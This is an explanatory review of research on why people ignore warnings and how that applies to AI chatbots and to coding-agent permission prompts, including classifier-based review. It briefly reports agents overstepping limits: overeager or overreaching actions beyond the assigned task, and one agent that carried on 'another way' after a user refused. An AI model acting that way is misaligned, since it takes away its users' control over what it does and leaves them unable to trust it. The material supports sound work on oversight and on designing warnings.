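People can become habituated to warnings even if every warning is correct. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) attributes this to an unconscious comparison. The brain forms a mental model of a warning when it first appears and checks later warnings against that model. If they match, the person relies on the memory and looks less closely at the screen.

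False alarms make people distrust warnings. A person who distrusts a warning may read every word and still not believe it. When hospital doctors override alerts, distrust is often the reason, since most of the alerts they override do not matter for the patient.

The third cause is that people reasonably judge some prompts not worth the time to read. Suppose reading a prompt properly takes $0.50 of a developer's time and a dangerous command would cost $5,000. Even if careful reading always catches the danger, it pays only when more than 1 prompt in 10,000 is dangerous. A developer who skims when the rate is 1 in 100,000 is using their time well, but at 1 in 1,000 they risk an average of $5 to save $0.50. They may also leave out losses that would fall on an employer or a customer. Reading is worth even less if refusing has no effect. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several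 requests, but the agent carried on another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether it still respected the limit.

Fatigue builds up over a session and weakens a person's response to everything, including warnings they have never seen before.

The table shows how people's attention to warnings should change under each cause.

| Change | Habituation | Distrust | Judgement about time | Fatigue |
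|---|---|---|---|---|
| The warning gets a new look | Recovers | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| The person has a night's rest | Partly recovers | Little change | Little change | Recovers |
| Warnings become more accurate | Little change | Recovers slowly | Recovers once the person knows | Little change |
| Mistakes cost the person more | Little change | Little change | Recovers | Little change |

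People often stop heeding warnings for several reasons at once, so a team has to change one thing at a time to tell the reasons apart. To separate distrust from habituation, for example, it could show two groups the same number of identical-looking warnings but make one group's warnings more accurate.

Asking people why they ignored a warning is a less reliable way to find the cause. Vance and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment in which 81% of participants ignored a download warning. Of those, 56% later blamed their daily exposure to warnings, an explanation that fits habituation and distrust equally well.

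### Habituation in the brain and on the phone

People start paying less attention to a warning almost at once. In an early brain-imaging study by Anderson, Kirwan, Vance and colleagues, activity in the visual processing centres dropped sharply after people had seen a warning only twice, according to the summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015).

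Vance and colleagues, the same group, then scanned the brains of 15 people once a day over a five-day working week and tracked their eye movements. Each day, participants saw 20 warnings four times in the same form and another 20 in four different forms, which added a symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. They also saw new pictures of ordinary software every day, so the researchers could distinguish habituation from tiredness.

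Attention to the warnings fell both within each session and over the week. The average number of eye fixations dropped from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Attention only partly recovered overnight, and the brain scans showed no significant recovery on the last day. Warnings that changed their appearance held attention better.

Participants saw 260 images a day while lying in a scanner, far more than anyone sees in ordinary life. The experiment also measured attention rather than behaviour, and someone who barely glances at a familiar warning can still obey it.

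Vance and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on people's own phones. For three weeks, 102 students chose, installed and ranked three Android apps each weekday from an app store that the researchers secretly controlled. Before each download, the store listed the app's permissions. The researchers told the students to reject any app with one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card. The students had to pass a quiz on these permissions first, and the researchers warned them that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

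The students saw fewer than five permission warnings a day on average. At the start, both groups rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, students whose warnings always looked the same rejected only 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing rejected 76%. Students were also more likely to heed a warning about a risky app after a break of at least a day, although the statistical evidence for this was weaker.

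Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so they may have learned to distrust the warnings. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this "crying wolf" explanation but point out that it applied to both groups. Varying the warnings' appearance prevented about two-thirds of the decline (21 of 32 percentage points), and distrust does not easily explain that difference. Distrust could explain the other 11 points, but so could boredom or a wish to finish the task quickly.

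### Carry-over from ordinary notifications

People can become habituated to a warning they have never seen if it looks like something they routinely dismiss. *The Fog of Warnings*, by Vance, Eargle and colleagues, tested this in 2019 with 600 people who sorted pictures of Batman into drawings and photographs. After each picture, a small notification reported their score, and they had to click "continue". A fake Firefox security message appeared after either the first picture or the fifteenth.

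Two of the messages, requests for the person's location and to install a browser add-on, looked much like the score notification. People who had already dismissed 14 notifications accepted these requests more often. Acceptance rose from about 25% to 46% for the location request and from about 25% to 39% for the add-on. Acceptance did not clearly change for two messages that looked different, one about saving a program and the other about opening a spreadsheet with macros.

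To check for fatigue, the researchers showed some people a picture of a yellow duck instead of a security message. People responded to the duck at about the same speed whether it came first or fifteenth, so they were probably not just tired or rushing. But the task lasted only about five minutes, so it gives little evidence about fatigue after a full day of prompts. The four messages also contained different requests, so their appearance may not explain all of the difference in how people responded.

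A journal paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports two field experiments and another brain-imaging study. Warnings were less prone to this carry-over when they looked different from ordinary notifications or required a different kind of response. The carry-over can happen even when people consciously know which message is which.

Permission prompts in coding agents are especially vulnerable to habituation. If a product uses the same box and buttons for running a test and wiping a database, the two prompts differ only in the text of the command, which a habituated user is least likely to read.

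### The experiment with 1,053 testers

The largest direct test of this problem is an August 2026 experiment in which Anthropic showed each of 1,053 paid testers one dangerous command among routine permission prompts. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. The dangerous command appeared only in the prompt's text, so approving it did no damage.

The testers refused 13.6% of the commands, and Anthropic's classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which makes it possible to fill in the whole comparison:

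| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little protection beyond the classifier. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6% of the commands instead of 89.0%.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. All four causes could have contributed to the testers' decline. They had seen dozens of similar boxes, had found the requests harmless, had little to lose from a mistake, and had been working for longer. Anthropic did not vary these conditions separately, and it does not say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. If the placement was not random, the testers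 who reached 50 prompts may have been people who clicked quickly from the start.

Developers might be more careful with their own code, but people who know that someone is evaluating them may also pay more attention than they would at work. Anthropic also makes the classifier and was about to turn it on by default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The published results cover only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Interpreting the comparison therefore also requires the false-alarm rates that Anthropic has published elsewhere.

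Even with these limits, the 13.6% figure is strong evidence against relying on approval prompts alone. Developers would have to be several times more careful than the testers to match the classifier on commands like these.

### What approval rates show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, having earlier given a figure of 93%. Many people may well approve by reflex, as Anthropic infers from the high rate, but the rate alone is poor evidence of it. If 1 request in 1,000 were dangerous, a user who refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%. A user who approved 97% would refuse 30 requests in every 1,000, at least 29 of them for some reason other than danger.

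Developers often step in for reasons other than danger. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. 65% said they step in because the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading the wrong way, while only 34% said they do so because it is about to run a risky or destructive command.

A more useful measure is how much more often people refuse dangerous requests than ordinary ones. Claude Code users refuse 3% of all requests. Anthropic's testers refused 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after 50 prompts. The two groups were doing different work, but the comparison suggests that the testers had almost stopped distinguishing dangerous requests from safe ones.

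Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This shows that most users want fewer prompts, but someone who once silenced prompts for a harmless test command counts the same as someone who always bypasses permissions.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files and 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Developers who carefully checked most or all of the agent's code were almost as likely to approve actions this way as the rest (61% compared with 67%). They may focus on the code because they expect to find more problems there, but an agent can delete a folder or leak a password without leaving any trace in the code.

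Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers of systems whose failure could injure people also reported less careful approval for six of the seven types of action. The survey relied on self-reports and cannot show what caused these differences, but it gives no reason to think that telling users about past problems will make them read prompts.

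Some people who approve automatically may still be supervising the agent. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. A prompt before every command adds little for a developer who watches the work and stops it when something looks wrong.

### Fewer prompts at better times

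Showing fewer prompts is the only remedy that addresses all four causes. People see less repetition and tire less. If the team removes the right prompts, those that remain are also more often worth reading. Vance and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment in which showing a dialog more often cut to a third the share of people who immediately noticed a change in its message.

However, replacing prompts with "always allow" choices can permit more than the user intended. Zhong and colleagues found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 file-misuse reports they studied. They did not count the sessions in which automatic approval caused no trouble, so this figure is not the risk per session. If ordinary commands keep failing in a badly fitted sandbox, the agent also keeps asking to run them outside it, and some users eventually turn the sandbox off.

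Better timing can make people more likely to heed warnings, without removing any. BYU Marriott's *Why We Disregard Security Warnings* describes an experiment in which 79% of people ignored security messages that appeared during a video, and 87% ignored them while transferring a confirmation code. People paid more attention when the message came after the video or while they waited for a page to load. This approach would suit coding agents, which can hold a risky command until the developer has stopped typing, but a warning about an attack already under way must appear immediately.

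### Changing how warnings look

Good evidence supports varying the appearance of security warnings, including the phone study's 21-point advantage after three weeks. But that study tested one group of students, and its researchers had also developed the technique. Nobody knows how long the benefit would last for a developer who sees 50 prompts a day. Constant changes could also make a genuine warning harder to recognise and a fake one more convincing. Changing the appearance doesn't help if a developer has correctly concluded that most of the prompts are pointless.

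Keeping routine prompts plain and giving rare, severe warnings a distinct look and way of responding is probably better. The carry-over experiments support this approach, as long as the special design stays rare. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) shows what happens when people see a strong design all the time.

In the first experiment, 2,277 people tried to play an online game and saw what looked like a Windows installation dialog. The dialog listed the software's publisher as Microsoft for some people and as "Miicr0s0ft" for others, a clue that the software might be harmful. In a later experiment, other people had to dismiss the same dialog repeatedly until one line of its text changed to an instruction to choose a different button.

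| Dialog | Installed suspicious software | Installed genuine software | Noticed the change at once after many repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 61% | 63% | 14% |
| Key text in yellow on black | 39% | 65% | 15% |
| Moving highlight and a delay | 31% | 60% | 59% |
| Retyping the key text | 32% | 60% | 73% |

Yellow text on a black background worked well when people saw it once, but after many repetitions it was no better than the plain dialog.

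### Forced delays and typed confirmation

The delay and the typing still worked after many repetitions because people could not continue automatically. In the delay version, a highlight moved from the risky option to the key text and the option stayed disabled for five seconds, so the experiment tested the highlight and the delay together. In the typing version, people had to type the publisher's name and could not paste it.

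Both versions roughly halved installations of the suspicious software and barely affected the genuine software. A second experiment, in which a game asked for access to files, had less encouraging results. Doubling the delay to ten seconds reduced approval of the dangerous request from 27% to 19%, but it also reduced approval of the harmless one from 36% to 24%. Typing reduced approval of the dangerous request from 51% with the plain dialog to 7%, and of the harmless one from 57% to 23%. The delay and typing groups each had fewer than 40 people, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that too much delay or effort makes people give up whether or not there is any danger.

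Some people also made an unsafe choice after reading the key text. Of the 31 people who copied out "Miicr0s0ft" and installed the software anyway, 23 could later pick the false name from a list. Typing had made them read the name, but they either did not see what it meant or did not care.

An AI agent's typed confirmation should make the user type the detail that matters, such as the name of the database to be erased, because typing "yes" would soon become as automatic as clicking. The repeated-dialog task took about five minutes, so it did not test whether typing would still hold people's attention after months. Typing was also the slowest option, so products should reserve it for actions that are rare and hard to undo.

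### Batching

A product can also collect an agent's changes and ask the user to review them together, as Zhong and colleagues' YoloFS does for files. The user then sees the combined result, which they might miss when approving small changes one at a time.

But the evidence does not yet show that people examine a batch more carefully. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 55% of developers found large or multi-file changes difficult to review, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code agents write. A list of 48,000 deleted files would alarm almost anyone, but people could easily miss one important deletion among 300 expected ones. A batch should therefore show deletions and changes outside the project at the top.

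### Automated review and the risk of complacency

Automated review has the strongest results against dangerous commands, and its performance doesn't decline with fatigue or repetition. It also leaves people fewer prompts to answer. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, the classifier had blocked anything in only about 10% of Claude Code sessions since mid-May.

The main objection to automated review is that it makes users complacent in other ways. A user who no longer sees prompts may give vaguer instructions, leave the agent running for longer and assume that anything it finishes is safe. There is also more finished work to review. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its business customers ship about 25% more code changes. Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more freedom added safeguards to compensate, and only 20% of all the developers logged or audited what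 their agents did. Users may also be out of practice when the classifier hands a decision back to them.

Complacency is unlikely to cancel the whole benefit of auto mode for obvious dangers. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier allowed 11%. Even if users of auto mode caught nothing themselves, their agents would have to attempt about eight times as many dangerous commands to do as much damage.

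This calculation does not apply to people who review carefully or to dangers the classifier handles badly, such as the overreach in Ji and colleagues' deliberately vague tasks. Anthropic described an earlier version of auto mode as "arguably" a regression for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. Such people exist, but the experiment suggests far more users believe they review carefully than actually do.

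## What warnings do to trust and reliance

A warning can change how much people trust all of an AI system's answers and actions, including those that carry no warning. Trust should match how reliable the system is on the task at hand, so lower trust is not always better, even for a system that makes mistakes.

A warning can lower people's trust in a chatbot without improving their decisions. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. Someone whom a warning leads to reject a fifth of the answers at random would reject about 2 wrong answers and 18 right ones. A more useful warning would also lower trust, but it might lead the person to reject 8 wrong answers and only 2 right ones.

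Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour, such as accepting an answer. The two often go together. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who reported more trust in an AI system also accepted more of its answers (r = 0.57). But *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which the nature of the task affected how much people relied on an AI system but not how much they said they trusted it.

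People can accept the right share of an AI's answers overall and still make bad decisions about which ones to accept. The AI in *To Believe or Not To Believe* was right 70% of the time, so the researchers expected well-calibrated people to accept about 70% of its answers. Someone who accepted 70% at random would meet that target but also accept about 70% of the wrong answers. The researchers therefore scored the wrong answers separately. People whose supporting information came from a language model caught far fewer wrong answers than people who had a PDF to check.

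### The 500-person health experiment

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether better risk information helps people trust chatbots more appropriately on health questions. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 500 US adults. The 116 people in the comparison group saw only the usual line "AI can make mistakes" below a simulated chatbot. The other 384 first read a set of cards, each describing one risk, with an example of a bad answer and an explanation of what was wrong.

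The four versions of the cards covered either general risks or risks specific to health, and some also explained how language models work. Everyone then watched the same five scripted health conversations and rated their trust on a five-point scale.

Average trust was 3.13 in the comparison group and 2.73 among people who had read the cards, a difference of just under half a standard deviation (d = -0.45). The health-specific cards lowered trust more than the general ones, even though both used health examples. Explaining how the models work had a smaller effect that could be due to chance.

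The cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Confidence averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. One possible reason is that many people wrote in their comments that they would verify important information, but few said what they would check or how.

The experiment does not show whether 2.73 is a better level of trust than 3.13. The scripted answers came unedited from ChatGPT, and no professional had validated them. The cards also showed a series of failures, which some participants found unrealistic. One wrote that the AI in the examples "gives substantially worse responses than any I have used".

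In the comparison group, people who scored lowest on a two-question test about AI trusted chatbots most and felt most confident about when to use them. The cards brought their trust closer to that of people who knew more. Only the more knowledgeable people became more confident after reading the cards, while confidence fell among people who dislike effortful thinking. A fall in confidence may be an improvement for someone who was overconfident, but the experiment could not test whether this was the case.

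Zhou and colleagues ran at least ten comparisons of this kind, so the finding about knowledge and trust (p = 0.033) could be due to chance. The finding about knowledge and confidence (p = 0.001) is less likely to be. There is also some evidence that teaching helps. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students who attended a workshop on AI accepted fewer of the prompts suggested to them and judged the AI's answers more accurately.

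The effect also seemed to depend on the task. After reading the cards, people favoured chatbots over web search less strongly for medical questions and for help living with a condition or impairment. For emotional companionship, they preferred chatbots whether or not they had read the cards. The estimates for the tasks overlap, so this pattern is tentative, but it is plausible that a warning about factual errors matters little to someone who wants company.

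All of these results concern attitudes, since nobody had to accept or reject an answer. People read the cards once, before the conversations, so the experiment did not test a runtime warning.

### Following right and wrong advice

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured how people responded to advice from GPT-4o. They gave 400 people two hard questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and two photographs of jars of beans to count. People answered alone, saw the advice, and answered again.

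One group got plain advice, and a second got the same advice with a disclaimer telling them to verify it. A third group saw red highlighting on words where the model's uncertainty was high. The fourth got advice that gave reasons for an answer without stating it. The table shows how often people switched to the advice on LSAT questions when it differed from their first answer.

| Form of advice | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
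|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Answer implied but not stated | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting made people 18 percentage points less likely to follow wrong advice, but also 14 points less likely to follow correct advice. The second drop could be due to chance. If both estimates are right, and following wrong advice does as much harm as rejecting correct advice, highlighting is worthwhile only when more than 44% of the advice that people disagree with is wrong. If following wrong advice does ten times as much harm, the threshold falls to about 7%.

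The disclaimer had the best result: people who saw it followed less wrong advice without following less correct advice. This is surprising for a static message, but it is weak evidence for putting one under every answer. It was the only significant improvement in the dozen comparisons of this kind that Bo and colleagues made (p = 0.04), so it could be a fluke. The disclaimer gave no clear improvement on the bean-counting task. Each person also saw it only four times, which is too few to get very used to it.

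On the LSAT questions, people's confidence rose more when they chose wrongly whether to follow the advice than when they chose correctly. People's own sense of whether they are using AI well is therefore a poor guide for a product team.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also reports correct and incorrect predictions separately. When people saw explanations from a language model, they agreed with 84.2% of correct predictions but recovered from 16.2% of wrong ones. When they saw the AI's estimated probabilities instead, the figures were 75.8% and 37.5%. These differences could be due to chance, but an overall agreement rate would have hidden the possible trade-off.

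Giving people something to check may work better than a general caution. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large preregistered experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Links to sources were associated with less overreliance.

### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that push people to think before they accept a suggestion. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

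In the simple designs, the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. The thinking-first designs made people choose an answer before seeing the suggestion, click to request it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| Design | All questions | Questions the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% |
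| Thinking first | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time with the simple designs and 48% with the thinking-first ones. Even with the thinking-first designs, they did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Thinking first made almost no difference to overall accuracy. The averages imply that accuracy on questions the AI got right fell from about 72% to 67%, which offset most of the gain on the questions it got wrong. This kind of friction is therefore most useful where following a wrong suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

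One of the simple designs resembled a runtime warning because it showed the AI's confidence only when that confidence was low. Its results did not differ clearly from those of the design that showed only an explanation.

*Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, an article in Communications of the ACM, reports that participants disliked the extra friction, though their ratings were milder than that suggests. They found the thinking-first designs more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but the differences in trust and in willingness to use the system could be due to chance. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist quoted in the article, expects professionals to tolerate such friction when the stakes are high and consumers to abandon products that impose it. His prediction is plausible, but the experiment cannot test it because it lasted only 15 minutes and used paid volunteers.

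Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more, although this depended on the measure. Both they and people who enjoy it less got better at spotting the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but only those who enjoy it clearly improved at the harder task of choosing the best replacement as well.

### An extra click before AI help

Friction can also come before people see a model's answer. In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (Collins, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 100 people answered 60 multiple-choice questions on four topics and could click to see a language model's answer. Some people had to click a second time if the question was on a topic where they had beaten the model in a short quiz. An extra screen compared the two scores and asked whether they really wanted the model's answer.

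People in this group asked for help less often on all four topics, including biology, where nobody saw the extra screen because nobody had beaten the model. Their accuracy did not change significantly, but the experiment had only 100 people and could have missed a modest loss.

The drop in biology should concern designers, because that was the topic where people had the most reason to use the model. After seeing that the model was weak at mathematics, for example, people may have assumed it was weak at biology too. Consistent with this, they gave lower estimates of its accuracy on every topic. The screen combined a click with unflattering information about the model, so the experiment cannot show whether the click or the information put people off.

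A coding agent could cause the same problem if it warned users that it was bad at editing databases and they stopped using it for tests, which it handles well. The warning should specify which tasks the weakness affects, and the team should check whether it changes how people use the agent for other tasks.

### Questions about an AI's plan

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) applied the thinking-first idea to plans. In the study, 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. Three of the plans contained a planted mistake, such as a missing step.

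Before giving their final view, one group had to identify an assumption behind one of the steps. A second group had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed. A third group did both tasks, and a fourth did neither.

People who answered the question about assumptions accepted fewer faulty plans than people who answered the "what if" question, but neither group differed clearly from people who had no question. The paper concludes that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively, but part of the gap between the two groups may come from the "what if" question making reviews worse.

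The paper's follow-up analysis adds to the doubt. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, it reports accuracy of 33% with the assumptions question and 52% with no question, which reverses the main result. It also reverses the difference between tasks, with higher accuracy on the faulty plans. The analysis may have accidentally modelled wrong answers instead of right ones. If so, the figures reported as accuracy would be error rates, and they would favour the assumptions question. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the experiment is weak support for adding such questions to an agent's approval screen.

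People who had to answer both questions rated them the most helpful, but they did not clearly catch more mistakes than people who were asked no questions. A team that chose a design by asking users which helped most could therefore pick the wrong one.

### Disclaimers as a sign of honesty

A disclaimer could raise trust if people take it as a sign that the system is honest about its limits. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reports this reaction from a survey of 52 people who rated short passages of advice about finance, health and AI. One participant said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information.

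The evidence for this effect is thin. It comes from open-ended comments, and the paper does not compare trust in the AI passages with and without a disclaimer. Moving the disclaimer or making it bold did not significantly change how much people said it influenced them. That measure is also unreliable, since people rated the disclaimer's influence at an average of 3.12 out of 5 even for passages without one.

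In Bo and colleagues' larger experiment, however, people who saw the disclaimer rated the advice as no more accurate, and less helpful, than people who got plain advice did. Some people may well read a disclaimer as a sign of honesty, but there is no good evidence that disclaimers raise trust on average.

Labels that present a system as trustworthy are a clearer risk. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which certifications raised people's trust in a system before they had used it and made them less vigilant.

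### Answers without a warning

If a product warns about some answers, people may assume it has checked the others and found them safe. Misinformation researchers call this the implied truth effect, because warnings on some false headlines can make unmarked ones seem more believable.

The evidence from AI systems is indirect and mixed. In Collins and colleagues' experiment, people also became more cautious about the topic that had no extra click, which is the opposite of what this effect predicts. Bo and colleagues' experiment gives some reason for concern, because highlighting was the only form of advice with which people's confidence clearly rose more after wrong choices than after right ones. People may have treated the unmarked words as verified, but the wrong choices also included rejecting good advice, so there are other explanations.

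None of these experiments directly tested whether people accept more wrong, unmarked answers when other answers carry warnings. The effect is therefore a plausible but not established risk for AI products. It would do the most damage with a detector that misses many dangers. A product can reduce the risk by stating what it checks, for example "This app checks doses but not interactions between drugs."

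### False alarms and misses

The joystick and image-search experiments by Dixon, Wiczorek and their colleagues suggest that false alarms weaken both compliance and reliance on silence, while misses leave compliance largely unchanged. These controlled experiments are good evidence about cause and effect, but they involved small groups of students doing simple tasks without chatbots or coding agents. The hospital evidence is consistent with the compliance findings, but it does not isolate false alarms as the cause.

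It is sometimes reasonable for people to comply less with warnings or rely less on the absence of one. A developer is right to doubt each of an agent's warnings if only 8% point to a real danger, and to keep a backup even when no warning appears if the detector misses one danger in ten. Distrust is harmful when the signal deserves trust. A team that lowers its warning threshold to catch a few more dangers may cause such distrust through the extra false alarms.

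## Testing a warning before and after release

A team has to measure whether a warning improves decisions or only lowers trust. It can do this in five steps: checking the trigger on labelled cases, checking the wording with a few users, running a controlled experiment, releasing the warning to a small share of users, and then monitoring whether its effect fades. The early steps require few resources and put nobody at risk, so they should come before anyone relies on the warning.

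### Checking the trigger

Some of the actions or conversations that people have labelled dangerous or harmless must stay hidden from whoever builds the trigger. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had three people label what 120 agent tools could do, such as spending money or deleting things. Yan used 20 of the tools to refine a classifier's instructions, then froze the instructions and tested them on the other 100. The classifier matched the human labels exactly on 69% of the unseen tools. It matched them on 72.5% of the full set, which implies about 90% on the 20 tools used to refine its instructions.

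Repeated runs also matter because they can reveal inconsistent labels. When Yan ran the classifier ten times on each of ten difficult tools, it gave five of them labels for the type of action that varied between runs.

Real examples of dangerous actions are hard to collect, because an agent has to attempt one in a real session and somebody has to notice. Anthropic had only 52 real overeager actions for its test of auto mode. Such a set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, so the true miss rate may be higher than the measured one. Anthropic also tuned part of the classifier on those 52 actions, which could make the measured rate too low.

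Synthetic cases can fill the gap if they vary enough. Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor on 120 violations, but these were five scripted versions of each of 24 templates, so they provide less information than 120 unrelated cases would. When part of the agent's activity record was missing, the monitor caught 51 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, compared with 69 when the record was complete.

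A perfect score on a small test set proves little. If a trigger catches all of n unrelated dangerous cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, which is 5% for 60 cases.

### Checking that people understand the message

The team can then show the message to about eight people who resemble the intended users, remove it after a few seconds, and ask what the danger was, what would happen if they continued, and what they would do instead. A misunderstanding shared by 25% of users has a 90% chance of appearing at least once among eight people, compared with 34% for one shared by 5% of users. The team can therefore use this test to find common misunderstandings, but not to estimate how common they are.

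Interviewers should ask open questions first, because a specific question can give away the answer. Specific questions are still useful afterwards, because they can reveal problems that people didn't mention. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) interviewed nine airport security officers about the fake weapons that X-ray machines add to images of real bags to test staff. Five officers said the fakes sometimes appeared in unrealistic positions, but only one mentioned it before the interviewer asked.

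### Measures that can mislead

The click-through rate counts careless and justified dismissals in the same way. Suppose two warning designs each appear 1,000 times, and 100 of each design's warnings are correct. With the first design, people continue past all 900 false alarms and 10 real dangers, a click-through rate of 91%. With the second, they continue past 500 false alarms and 50 real dangers, a rate of 55%. The second design lets through five times as many dangers and stops 400 harmless tasks, even though its lower click-through rate makes it look far better.

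The clickthrough rate can also include warnings that nobody saw, which look the same in the data as warnings that people heeded. Firefox's original rate for certificate warnings was 4.3%, which included warnings inside embedded parts of a page. When Akhawe and Felt counted only warnings that filled the whole tab, the rate was 33.0%.

Comparing approval rates per prompt can be misleading when two designs show different prompts. In Yan's experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Some reviewed every action themselves. Others first wrote standing rules that told the agent to allow, ask about or never take certain kinds of action. People with standing rules approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40.3% for people who saw them all. But the rules had already allowed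 or blocked some of these actions without a prompt. When those are included, 60.4% of overreaching actions went ahead with standing rules, which is the fairer figure to compare with 40.3%.

People with standing rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18.0 for people who approved every action, and felt about as much in control. A team that compared the two designs only on interruptions and satisfaction would have chosen the standing rules, even though they let more overreach through.

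The number of unsafe approvals can also mislead, because a screen that frightened people into refusing everything would reduce it to zero. The team therefore has to count how many legitimate requests people approve, and it should also record how much effort people spend. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment with 80 volunteers, the consequence summary had the fewest unsafe approvals, but people rated their workload at 43.0 out of 100, compared with 27.3 for the short description.

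### Separating better judgement from greater caution

Signal detection theory combines the two approval rates into an index called d' ("d-prime"), which measures how well people tell unsafe requests from harmless ones:

d' = z(share of unsafe requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. Someone who refuses both kinds of request equally often has a d' of 0, however cautious they are.

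People who saw the short description refused 45.0% of unsafe requests and 8.3% of harmless ones. The corresponding z values are −0.13 and −1.38, and subtracting the second from the first gives a d' of about 1.26. The same calculation for all four screens gives:

| Screen | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 |
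| Full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 |
| Consequence summary | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 |

People with the better screens refused more unsafe and harmless requests, but they were also better at telling the two apart. If the summary had only made people more cautious, d' would have stayed at 1.26, and people who refused 75.8% of unsafe requests would also have refused about 29% of harmless ones, twice the actual figure.

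If every decision is treated as independent, a rough 95% interval for the gain from the short description to the summary is about 0 to 1.1. For the gain from the log to the summary, it is about −0.4 to 0.7, so that improvement could easily be due to chance.

If a group refuses all or none of the requests of one kind, z is infinite, and the usual remedy is to add half a case to each count. The index does not reflect how common danger is or how serious each kind of mistake is, so a team should use it to compare screens and then weigh the consequences of mistakes separately.

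### How many people an experiment needs

The main reason for the uncertainty is the size of the study. To compare two rates, p₁ and p₂, the number of independent decisions needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference that does not exist to 5%. The 0.84 gives 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Unsafe approvals were 32.5% with the log and 24.2% with the summary, so:

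n = 7.84 × (0.219 + 0.183) ÷ 0.083² ≈ 460

But decisions by the same person are not independent, because a careful person tends to be careful every time. If each person makes m decisions with a correlation of ρ between them, the team has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With six unsafe requests per person and an assumed correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.5, and the experiment would need 690 decisions from 115 people in each group. Hossain and colleagues had 20 people per group, which gave them an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the summary cut unsafe approvals from 32.5% to about 14%.

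A correlation of 0.3 would raise the requirement to about 190 people per group. Showing each person 12 unsafe requests instead of six would lower the requirement from 115 people per group to about 80, but longer sessions tire people. An experiment that plants only one unsafe request per person avoids the correlation but needs the full 460 people per group.

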